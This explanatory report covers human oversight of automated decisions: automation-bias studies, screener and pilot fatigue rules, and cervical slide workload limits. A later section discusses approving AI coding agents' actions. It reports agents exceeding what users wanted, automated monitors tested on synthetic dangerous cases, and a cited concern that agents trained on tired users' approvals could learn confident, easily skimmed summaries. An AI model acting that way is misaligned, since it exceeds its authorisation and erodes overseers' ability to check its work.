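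Feedback on every case can lead reviewers to miss more rare errors, even though feedback helped Mackworth's volunteers. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect in experiments where participants learned after each answer whether it was right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing next time. If the office's software displayed "correctly approved" after almost every file, Carla might become less likely to question the next one.

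### Following a failing heart-sound classifier

Automation bias can affect a reviewer even on the first file of the day and even when errors are common, as they were in the mammography experiment described earlier.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system gets steadily worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers set the recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, six of the second ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

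Half the participants saw the recommendation first. The others had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before they saw it, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this technique, called cognitive forcing, to help people reject bad advice.

The participants' final answers were 81% correct in the first block and 58% correct in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, and the participants accepted 42% of them. When the system was 90% accurate, the participants did worse than the system would have done alone. When it was 60% accurate or less, they did better than the system but worse than people who hadn't yet seen its advice.

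Forming a judgment before seeing the recommendation didn't help overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The initial answers of those who judged first hadn't become less accurate during the session, so tiredness probably doesn't explain the decline. Some must have recorded the right answer and then abandoned it. They also lost confidence in their own judgment sooner than they lost trust in the system, perhaps because of its advertised accuracy.

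Few people realised that the system was becoming less reliable. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

The study describes all its participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still working under supervision. It found no effect of experience, but it included only 11 experienced doctors, too few to settle the question. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it impossible to tell how much of the last block's result came from the wrong recommendations alone. The participants had little information about the patients, whereas hospital doctors could examine a patient and order another test. However, a fault in a hospital would probably be subtler, which could make it harder to notice.

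The result weakens the case for the EDPS's suggestion that reviewers record their own decision first. The records are still useful, because without them the researchers could not have seen that people were giving up correct answers.

### When doctors see the results of their decisions

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 105 doctors saw a series of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

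The labels were meaningless, since in each group 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. The doctors still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50.

The doctors' decisions may have helped to hide the error. A doctor who rarely treats a group sees few of its members recover, and may conclude from this that the treatment doesn't work on them. Similarly, if a bank's loan officers reject almost everyone with a low score, they'll never learn how many of those people would have repaid. In a second experiment, the treatment had no effect on anyone, and the doctors failed to realise this.

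The doctors in the experiment had no medical history or test results to check the labels against. In practice, that information might give them more reason to doubt the labels. But the experiment shows that seeing outcomes may not be enough to correct a reviewer's trust in a system. As with the sepsis model described earlier, someone has to compare results across many patients.

Less experienced reviewers may need more protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback, or 9.6 points among students. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* also identifies young pathologists as the most vulnerable. A hospital that assigns AI review to junior staff because it looks routine could be choosing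 the people most misled by wrong advice.

### Does it help to know about automation bias?

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on reviewers' awareness of automation bias, but experimental evidence on whether awareness reduces that bias is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports experiments in which a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task. But a warning didn't stop the Italian and German professionals described earlier from following a discriminatory AI, although they had a financial reason to follow it.

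Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the law makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, when the duty should fall on the deployer instead, or at least on both. The bias arises at the deployer, which sets the caseload and decides how to treat people who disagree.

They also point out that automation bias is hard to prove. When a reviewer approves a refusal, an authority has to know whether the refusal was wrong, and for many decisions nobody can be certain of the right answer. Even if the approval was wrong, the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the system. They want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, and both providers and deployers to be accountable. This would at least prevent a warning label from becoming the accepted solution if experiments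 show that it doesn't work.

### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

A 2015 EU regulation sets a much more specific rule for airport security. When X-ray images of cabin baggage arrive in an uninterrupted flow, screeners normally may not review them for more than 20 minutes at a time. They must then spend at least ten minutes away from the images, either on a break or on another task such as searching bags by hand.

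*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports an airport security expert's belief that the number comes from vigilance experiments like Mackworth's. The number doesn't come from research on baggage screening. People in the vigilance experiments wait for a simple signal, whereas a screener searches a complicated image for many possible objects and decides about each bag.

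In an earlier simulation by the same research group, professional screeners worked for 60 minutes, either continuously or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening. Their detection rate didn't decline. They became faster and, after the first 20 minutes, raised fewer false alarms. Those who worked without breaks reported more distress. One bag in eight contained a threat, far more than at a real airport, so the simulation couldn't show how screeners perform when threats are very rare.

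The researchers then spent four months at an international airport comparing 22 screeners who were allowed to work for up to 60 minutes with 19 who kept to about 20. All worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The two groups detected almost the same share of fictional threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. Within the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when screeners were handling many images a minute.

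This pattern counts against boredom as the main cause, because bored screeners should have done worst when few bags came through. Buser and colleagues think busy screeners save effort as the session goes on. They look at each image for less time and send fewer bags for a manual search, so they miss more threats.

An earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser and colleagues summarise, covered sessions of up to 30 minutes. Detection was stable at a slow pace. At more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. The miss rate therefore more than doubled, from 6% to 13%, and most of the increase came after 20 minutes, when the EU rule would have moved the screener to another task.

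The largest of these studies, *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024), analysed 642,035 test images seen by 1,482 screeners over two years. It excluded sessions longer than 25 minutes, so it covers sessions within or close to the current limit. Detection declined slightly during a session, rather than holding steady for 20 minutes and then dropping suddenly. The decline was larger at a fast pace. Screeners also did better in a quiet room than beside the noisy queue.

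Both recent airport studies found that differences between screeners mattered much more than time on task. In the four-month study, these differences explained about 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as session length, pace, time of day and date combined. An airport might therefore gain more from better selection and training than from changing the time limit by ten minutes.

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could eventually allow screening sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, if studies at other airports and at ordinary checkpoints confirm their results. Their study can't justify compulsory 60-minute sessions, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and their average session lasted about 35 minutes. Most survey respondents found it difficult to continue after 30 to 40 minutes.

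### Reading mammograms in reverse order

Two people read each mammogram in the English breast screening programme. They often work through a batch in the same order, so if attention fades, both may be least attentive to the same mammograms at the end. Reversing the order for the second reader would mean that one reader is still fresh for those mammograms.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of almost 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres, published in 2016. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women in the reversed-order group and 0.87% of those in the same-order group, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The share of women called back for further tests was also practically the same, at 4.14% and 4.17%.

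This shows that reversing the order has little benefit, but it is a weak test of whether attention fades. Suppose each reader finds 80% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 70% in the second, the two readers' misses are unrelated, and the programme detects any cancer that either of them flags. If they use the same order, both miss 4% of the cancers in the first half and 9% in the second, or 6.5% on average. If they use opposite orders, both miss 6% throughout. Even if each reader's detection rate fell by ten percentage points, then, using the same order would miss only about 28 more cancers than using opposite orders in a group the size of the trial's, too few for the trial to distinguish from chance.

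The researchers looked for a fall in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch and found none. The typical batch contained only about 35 cases, though, and readers set their own pace. The trial gives a screening service little reason to impose a 20-minute limit on its readers, but it doesn't show that they could read for three hours without a break.

### When a time limit is justified

The case for a fixed time limit is strongest when reviewers can't control the pace or go back to what they missed. An officer watching passport gates can do neither. If someone follows another passenger through while the officer isn't paying attention, the officer has no second chance to see it. Border Force's recommended 30 minutes and maximum of one hour are reasonable precautions on this evidence, although nobody appears to have tested whether those are the right limits for passport gates.

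The 20-minute limit on continuous screening has fair support at busy airport checkpoints. Detection fell noticeably between 20 and 30 minutes when screeners worked at a fast pace, and a missed bomb could kill hundreds of people. The limit is harder to defend for a quiet remote screening room, where detection stayed stable for longer. An airport could allow 40 minutes there when few bags are arriving and keep 20 minutes for busy periods. Its software already records the number of images, so an inspector could check whether the airport had kept to both limits.

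The stricter limit requires more staff. With ten minutes away from the screen after every 20 minutes of screening, an airport needs 30 screeners to keep 20 screens staffed. With ten minutes away after every 40, it needs 25. The real difference is smaller, because screeners do other necessary work between sessions. But if a strict limit leaves too few people at the screens, each has to work faster, and a fast pace is what made detection decline.

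For Carla, a limit on pace makes more sense than a required break every 20 minutes. She can reopen a file, rest briefly between cases and spend longer on a difficult one if the office doesn't rush her. If it allows only 86 seconds per file, those breaks won't give her time to read the payslips.

A break also doesn't change how rare errors are or how persuasive the system's answer is. When Carla comes back, about 3% of the files will still be wrong, and she'll still see the system's decision at the top of each one. To find out whether she needs a time limit at all, the office could compare how many known errors she catches early and late in a session. If she misses as many in the first ten minutes as in the last ten, it should look for a different remedy.

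## Fatigue from long hours and repeated decisions

If the benefits office found that its reviewers caught fewer errors late in the day, it would have to learn why before changing the rota, because fatigue has four sources and each needs a different remedy.

| Source | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep loss | David sat up all night with a sick child | A night's sleep |
| Time of day | An officer watches passport gates at 4 a.m. | A daytime shift |
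| Hours on duty | A reviewer is in the eleventh hour of a shift | Going home |
| Decisions already made | A reviewer opens her 250th file | A smaller pile or a different task |

Sources of fatigue often occur together. Night workers have to stay alert when the body is least ready for it, and then sleep during the day. The US regulator of truck safety noted that daytime sleep is shorter and poorer than night sleep (FMCSA, 2011).

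Hours on duty are only a rough guide to how tired someone is. The National Academies' *Keeping Patients Safe* (2004), a report on nurses' working conditions, cites several studies in which people felt more tired after 12-hour shifts than after 8-hour ones. But mineworkers reported no difference, and computer operators felt less tired after switching to 12-hour shifts. Longer shifts usually mean more days off, which may explain some of the exceptions.

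### Sleep pressure and the body clock

In 1982 the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed that two processes control when people sleep. Sleep pressure builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The body clock raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours, however long the person has been awake.

A common version of the model puts sleep pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, with *t* in hours:

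- awake: pressure = 1 − (1 − starting pressure) × e^(−t/18.2)
- asleep: pressure = starting pressure × e^(−t/4.2)

Sleep pressure falls faster during sleep than it rises while awake, so eight hours of sleep can make up for sixteen hours awake. For someone who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. every night, sleep pressure is about 0.09 on waking and 0.62 at bedtime.

The alertness score, out of 100, is 100 × (1 − pressure + body clock effect). The table uses an assumed body clock effect that ranges from −0.15 at 4 a.m. to +0.15 at 4 p.m. Real models use other scales. In a new example, Helen watches passport gates at night.

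| Person and time | Sleep pressure | Body clock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla at 10 a.m., up since 7 | 0.23 | 0 | 77 |
| Carla at 6 p.m. the same day | 0.50 | +0.13 | 63 |
| David at 10 a.m., up since 7 the previous morning | 0.79 | 0 | 21 |
| Helen at 4 a.m., up since 7 the previous morning | 0.71 | −0.15 | 14 |
| Helen at 4 a.m., after a nap from 2 to 6 p.m. | 0.51 | −0.15 | 34 |

Without a nap, Helen scores slightly lower than David, even though he has been awake six hours longer, because his body clock has passed its low point. The nap more than doubles her score, but she is still far less alert than Carla.

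Scheduling software applies the same method to a whole roster. It estimates when each person will sleep, calculates a score for every hour of the shift and flags the hours that score below a chosen threshold. The scheduler can then move the start time, add a nap or assign a second person. Commercial models also account for jet lag, grogginess after waking and sleep lost on earlier nights.

The software usually has to estimate how much people sleep. David's roster shows him off duty from 5 p.m. to 9 a.m., so a program would assume he slept normally and give him Carla's score of 77 instead of 21. It would also give Elena the same score whether she had reviewed 20 files or 250.

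David may not know how impaired he is either. In a 2003 experiment by Hans Van Dongen and colleagues, people who slept six hours a night or less for two weeks performed steadily worse, but their sense of sleepiness rose only slightly after the first few days.

### Hours limits at nuclear plants

US rules on fitness for duty at nuclear plants, known as Part 26, limit the hours of control-room operators, some maintenance workers, armed guards and others whose mistakes could endanger the plant. eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, from the US government's online copy of federal regulations, sets these limits:

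- at most 16 hours of work in any 24 hours, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days
- at least 10 hours off between shifts, or 8 when a crew is changing its schedule
- at least 34 hours off in a row in any nine days.

An operator who works 16 hours straight can therefore work only 10 of the next 32.

Plants must also either give workers a minimum number of days off or keep their average week to no more than 54 hours, measured over up to six weeks. For 12-hour shifts, the minimum for operators is an average of two and a half days off a week, which results in a 54-hour week. Guards need three days off, which results in 48 hours, and maintenance workers need two, which results in 60. The 54-hour average is therefore looser than the days-off minimum for guards and stricter for maintenance workers.

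The rule counts nearly all the time a person works for the plant, including meetings and training. It also counts breaks, unless the worker has a reasonable chance and a suitable place to sleep. This fits the two-process account, in which a coffee break doesn't reduce sleep pressure. The plant can leave out shift handovers and up to about 30 minutes of unscheduled work from home, such as phone calls, in each break between shifts. A second job with another employer doesn't count, however tiring it is.

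The numerical limits do not change with the time of day. The plant must also arrange shifts to prevent impairment from fatigue, but the rule sets no numerical standard for doing so.

The work-hour limits have several exceptions. During the first 60 days of a reactor shutdown, operators on outage work need only three days off in every 15, although the daily and weekly maximums still apply. None of the limits apply in a declared emergency. A plant can also waive a limit for one person under eCFR's *§ 26.207 Waivers and exceptions*. A manager must first decide that the extra work is necessary for safety or security. A trained supervisor must then assess the worker, normally face to face, no more than four hours before the extra work begins. The assessment must cover at least the last 14 days of work and the time of day. There is reason to doubt some of these assessments, because the supervisor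 may badly need the worker to stay. But the plant must record the reasons for each waiver, and once a year it must review everyone who received more than one and check whether it employs enough people.

David is tired because he lost sleep at home, so none of the hours limits would stop him from working. A separate provision of Part 26 lets workers who are within the limits declare themselves too tired to work without fear of reprisals, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. A benefits office could adopt the same rule with little disruption, since David's files can wait until the next day.

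The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed more flexible fatigue requirements in June 2026, in the draft rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule would let nuclear plants use other fatigue controls for up to 60 days when outside conditions force staff to stay on site. The NRC offered similar exemptions during the COVID-19 pandemic, on condition that plants managed fatigue in other ways.

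### Hours limits for airline pilots

The airline rules, known as Part 117, take more account of the body clock. They limit the flight duty period, which runs from when a pilot reports for a flight until the aircraft parks after the last flight of that period. The maximum length depends on the start time and the number of flights. These are some of the limits in eCFR's *Table B to Part 117*, for crews without extra pilots to relieve them.

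| Start time | One flight | Four flights | Seven or more flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 3:59 a.m. | 9 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |
| 5 to 5:59 a.m. | 12 hours | 12 hours | 10.5 hours |
| 7 to 11:59 a.m. | 14 hours | 13 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 5 to 9:59 p.m. | 12 hours | 11 hours | 9 hours |
| 11 to 11:59 p.m. | 10 hours | 9 hours | 9 hours |

The limits reduce work at the worst hours but do not rule it out. A pilot who starts a single long flight at 5 p.m. can still be on duty at 5 a.m.

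The number of flights matters because each one adds a take-off and a landing, which are among the most demanding parts of a pilot's job. Limits for reviewers could also depend on how demanding the work is. For example, a hospital could set a shorter maximum shift for a radiologist who has many difficult scans to read.

The start time is based on the pilot's body clock, so a pilot who has just crossed many time zones may have to use the time at home. According to the *Guide to Part 117 Flight-Time Limitations and Rest Requirements* (2015), pilots count as adjusted to a new area after 72 hours there or 36 consecutive hours free from duty. Those who haven't adjusted may lose 30 minutes from their maximum.

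*14 CFR 117.25*, as reproduced by the pilots' union ALPA, requires that pilots get at least 10 hours of rest before each duty period, including an opportunity for 8 uninterrupted hours of sleep. Pilots who have been away for more than a week and traveled across more than 60 degrees of longitude must get 56 hours of rest when they return home. The airline must provide the opportunity to sleep but can't make pilots use it.

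If something unexpected happens before take-off, the captain and the airline can agree to extend the duty by up to two hours. Once in the air, the crew can exceed the limit by as much as they need to land safely. Part 117 covers passenger flights, and its largest exception is for all-cargo operations, which are exempt unless the airline opts in. Cargo airlines do much of their flying at night, when the body clock makes it hardest to stay alert, so the exception has more to do with the cost of the rules than with pilots' fatigue.

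### Managing fatigue instead of counting hours

An airline can exceed the limits in Part 117 if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves its fatigue risk management system. Under *14 C.F.R. § 117.7*, the system must protect against fatigue-related accidents at least as well as the ordinary limits do. It needs a policy, training, a way for crews to report fatigue, monitoring of crew fatigue, a process for reporting incidents and an evaluation of the results. Under FAA guidance, the approach is optional and can cover all or part of an airline's operation.

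An airline might want to run a route that needs 14 and a half hours of duty starting at 8 a.m., half an hour over the limit. It could predict the crew's alertness with a model, then ask pilots on trial flights to wear sleep monitors and take reaction tests. If the trial pilots were as alert at the end of duty as pilots on a permitted route, the airline would have a case for approval.

A pilot who starts at 8 a.m. after a full night's sleep may well be more alert at 10:30 p.m. than one who legally works until 5 a.m. A fixed limit can therefore allow a more dangerous schedule than the one it prohibits.

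However, the airline that gains from the longer duty also collects most of the evidence that it is safe. Fatigue-related crashes are too rare for anyone to compare crash rates on one route, so the FAA has to rely on reaction tests and pilots' reports. These reports are useful only if pilots can admit to being tired without getting into trouble. George, the benefits clerk whose manager questions every decision he overturns, would probably not report that he was too tired to work.

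Fixed limits on hours are a better default than fatigue management, because they are easier to check and a tired worker can cite them. Fatigue management suits an operator with enough staff and data to test whether longer shifts are equally safe. A benefits office that doesn't know how many errors its reviewers catch couldn't run that test.

Most office reviewers would never reach the limits set for pilots or nuclear operators. Elena could review 250 files in her seven-and-a-half-hour day without exceeding any of them.

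### Mammograms in the late morning

Evidence on whether judgement declines within an ordinary working day is harder to interpret. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms at workshops. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Among 1,000 women without cancer, that would mean about 173 false alarms in the early morning and 283 in the late morning.

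Sleep pressure and the body clock don't explain this well. In the model above, a rested person's score hardly changes between 8 a.m. and noon, because the body clock's rising effect offsets the growing sleep pressure. The readers may have become tired from reading images, or those who read in the early morning may have differed from those who read later.

A fall in specificity also doesn't show that readers missed more cancers, since a more suspicious reader may find more tumours too. The English trial of 1.2 million women described earlier found no fall in cancer detection as readers worked through a batch. The workshop figures are therefore not a good reason for a hospital to move its screening to 8 a.m., but it could check whether its own readers' false-alarm rate changes during the morning.

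Mou and colleagues also studied people who had labelled small pictures of objects such as cats and trucks. They identified nine whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the two halves of a session. All nine had passed the attention checks, which suggests that these checks can miss such a decline. More than 2,500 people labelled the pictures, so the result shows only that a few people may decline sharply.

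### The parole judges

The best-known evidence that repeated decisions impair judgement comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers suggested that making one decision after another makes judges more likely to choose the easy option, which in parole cases is leaving the prisoner in prison.

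Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. These prisoners succeeded in about 15% of cases, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. If a session began with eight represented prisoners and ended with four unrepresented ones, the approval rate would fall from 35% to 15% even if the judge never tired.

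Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained when they took legal representation into account. The order of lawyers also can't easily explain a fall to almost zero. But Andreas Glöckner pointed out in 2016 that favourable rulings took longer than refusals, about seven minutes compared with five. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore tend to finish the session with refusals. Glöckner's simulations suggested that such planning could produce a large part of the apparent effect.

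A 2016 test also cast doubt on the broader theory behind the study, that using self-control on one task weakens it on the next. The test involved 23 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, and found almost no effect. The parole data are therefore weak support for a rule that limits the number of decisions in a row. Comparing early and late files, as suggested for Carla, would give an office better evidence, as long as the files came in random order.

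### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who use AI agents may make dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, for example, write and run software for a user. In their manual modes, they ask for permission before certain actions, such as running a command that could delete files. The user then acts as the reviewer while also trying to get work done.

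Someone who repeatedly sees the same kind of request, with nothing bad happening after each approval, may stop reading it. Psychologists call this habituation. Unlike tiredness, it is specific to a particular signal. A habituated user may click through the fiftieth permission request without reading it and still spot a mistake in an email a minute later, while a tired user would be more likely to miss both. Sleep relieves tiredness, but reducing habituation requires changing the request or showing it less often. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues found that people's visual response to a security warning dropped sharply the second time they saw it, and dropped less if the warning changed its appearance.

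In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of computer reminders sent to 112 clinicians. The clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them during one patient's visit, and fewer still when many were repeats. The researchers found no separate effect of how busy the clinicians were.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August of that year the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which concludes that many users approve by reflex. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work.

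Neither approval rate proves much on its own, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated reviewer at OpenAI approves about 99% of the requests it receives. In tests, it still blocked 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. Users may also reject a plan simply because they want the work done differently.

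Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

The decline could reflect habituation, tiredness, the rarity of dangerous commands or impatience to finish. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automated alternative was better. But testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most would still have run if the testers had stayed as attentive as they were early on.

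Many users stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users, so some of them may have switched from approving actions to monitoring the agent live.

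### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", and they fear that oversight could also degrade the agent. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals could teach agents to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then have even less reason to look closely, and their approvals would become an even less reliable sign of good work.

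Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. Deployers could also plant known errors in an agent's work and give users a break or more training when they miss one. These breaks don't depend on tired people noticing that they are tired, which is an advantage given Van Dongen's results. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking users this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge users' performance.

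Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The feedback loop is also a prediction, and the paper doesn't test whether breaks or rotation make people better at reviewing agents. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people miss more as requests accumulate, but not that reviewing agents causes lasting harm.

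### Would limits on hours help?

A limit on hours would do little to stop reviewers from becoming habituated to repeated requests. An agent that asks for permission once a minute makes its fiftieth request within an hour, long before a reviewer would reach a nuclear operator's 16-hour limit. Shorter sessions, like an airport screener's 20 minutes at a time, might restore some attention through breaks, but the reviewer would return to the same requests.

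Rules on working hours would be more useful for agents that work overnight. Suppose an agent asks an engineer at 3 a.m. whether it may restart a database. She has just woken up, close to the time when her body clock makes her least alert. She approves the request in two minutes, lies awake for an hour and starts work at nine.

Those two minutes wouldn't count under the nuclear rule, which excludes unscheduled work from home that takes less than about half an hour. The airline rule is a better model because it requires a pilot's rest to include the opportunity for eight *uninterrupted* hours of sleep. A company could apply this to anyone who approves an agent's actions. The company would then need a second person on duty at night, or an agent that waits until morning for approval.

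### Fewer and better-chosen requests

For daytime work, reducing the number of approval requests looks more promising. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where they needed no approval. The other 720 would have interrupted the user, but an automated reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the rejections and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

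Reviewing 720 requests at 20 seconds each would take four hours. The user could spend five minutes on each of the three remaining requests and finish in 15 minutes. She might also read them more carefully, because they are rare and each one signals a possible problem.

The disadvantage is that she never sees what the automated reviewer wrongly approves. Suppose 10 of the 720 actions are dangerous. If she reviewed them all and did as well as Anthropic's testers, she would stop one or two. An automated reviewer that catches 90% would stop nine. The tenth would run without her seeing it, but she would probably have approved it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and human testers caught 6 of the 116 that it allowed.

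The software developer Simon Willison agrees that automated review is better than constant requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. That failure rate is serious if one of those commands deletes a company's customer records. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems that customers use.

What an agent asks the user to approve matters as well as how many requests it makes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. That works for changes the user can undo, such as edits to a document, but the agent should ask before taking irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

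Anthropic's analysis of its automated check shows that people could also usefully answer questions about what they have authorised. In most of the failures it examined, the software correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes may not expect it to overwrite their history. Because she already knows what she meant, she could answer a question such as "This will permanently overwrite the earlier versions. Is that what you wanted?" in a few seconds, even late in the day.

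## A legal workload limit: reviewing machine-screened cervical slides

Since 2003, American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have used machines to choose which cells on each slide a person looks at. Federal law limits how many of these slides one person may review in a day. The limit depends on the reviewer's hours and accuracy, and on how much of each slide she examines.

### What the technologist does

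In a Pap test, a laboratory puts cells from the cervix on a glass slide, and a technologist looks for abnormal ones that could become cancer. Without a machine, she searches the whole slide through a microscope.

The ThinPrep Imaging System changes the first step by scanning the slide and picking 22 small areas, called fields of view, using features such as the size and darkness of the cells' nuclei. A rival system, FocalPoint, picks ten. The technologist can report the slide as negative if every field looks normal, but must review the whole slide if any field looks abnormal.

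Screening can therefore miss an abnormal slide because the machine doesn't mark the abnormal cells, or because the technologist sees them and thinks they are normal. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) cites a trial in which most misses were of the second kind.

### A daily maximum and a personal limit

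Congress passed the law behind the limit in 1988, a year after the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", laboratories that gave screeners a reason to rush. In *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), the pathologist Ann Moriarty recalls that some technologists, working without a machine's help, were paid per case or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

The regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, has four main parts:

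- A technologist may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, counting every laboratory where she works.
- She must take at least eight hours over 100 slides. If she screens for four hours, her maximum is 50.
- A technical supervisor must set a personal limit for her, based on her performance, and reassess it at least every six months.
- The laboratory must not use the maximum as a performance target.

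The laboratory judges a technologist's performance by rechecking 10% of the slides she called negative and comparing her abnormal findings with the supervisor's. A technologist who misses too much can get a lower limit. Work at a second job also counts toward the limit, which it does not under the nuclear rule on working hours.

The adjustment for shorter days also limits screening speed to one slide every 4.8 minutes. Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector quoted by Paxton, points out that a laboratory screening only one slide a year could break the rule by screening it in four minutes.

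The personal limit has worked less well. Bredt estimated in 2010 that 95% to 99% of technologists had theirs set at the maximum. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the same year that supervisors weren't setting individual limits as the law required. Federal inspectors still find this problem. The *Summary Statement of Deficiencies* (2024) records that one laboratory had no proper written procedures for setting personal limits, reassessing them or reducing them for shorter workdays.

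Laboratories also overlook breaches of the daily maximum. When a technologist exceeds her limit, the laboratory must rescreen all her slides from that day. But Bredt had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself. He found breaches with a calculator, because the usual forms made it easy to check the number of slides but not the hours.

### Counting half a slide

The first instructions for the ThinPrep system allowed 200 slides a day and counted each slide once, whether or not the technologist had reviewed all of it. That figure came from a trial in which 22% of slides needed a full review. Faison (2012), in *Workload Issues for Computer-Aided Cytology Devices*, explains how the FDA worked out the time for each kind of slide:

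1. The law allows 100 full reviews in 480 minutes, so a full review takes about 4.8 minutes.
2. At 200 slides in 480 minutes, the average slide in the trial took 2.4 minutes.
3. Full reviews account for 22% of 4.8 minutes, or about 1.05 minutes of that average. The other 1.35 minutes are for the marked fields.
4. A slide that needs both takes 1.35 + 4.8 = 6.15 minutes.

Suppose a technologist works in a laboratory where half the slides need both. At these speeds, 200 slides would take her twelve and a half hours. Under the old instructions, the laboratory could still have assigned her all 200, and she could have finished them in an eight-hour day only by rushing.

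In 2010 the FDA told laboratories to count the work done on each slide instead. A review of the marked fields counts as 0.5, a full review as 1, and both as 1.5. The day's total can't exceed 100. If every slide goes through the machine and a share *p* of them needs both reviews, then:

average count per slide = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 1.5 × p = 0.5 + p

daily limit = 100 ÷ (0.5 + p)

At 22%, the average slide counts as 0.72 and the limit is 138 slides.

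| Share needing both reviews | Limit under the 2010 count | Time for 200 slides at the trial's speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 188 slides | 5 hours |
| 22% | 138 slides | 8 hours |
| 50% | 100 slides | 12.5 hours |

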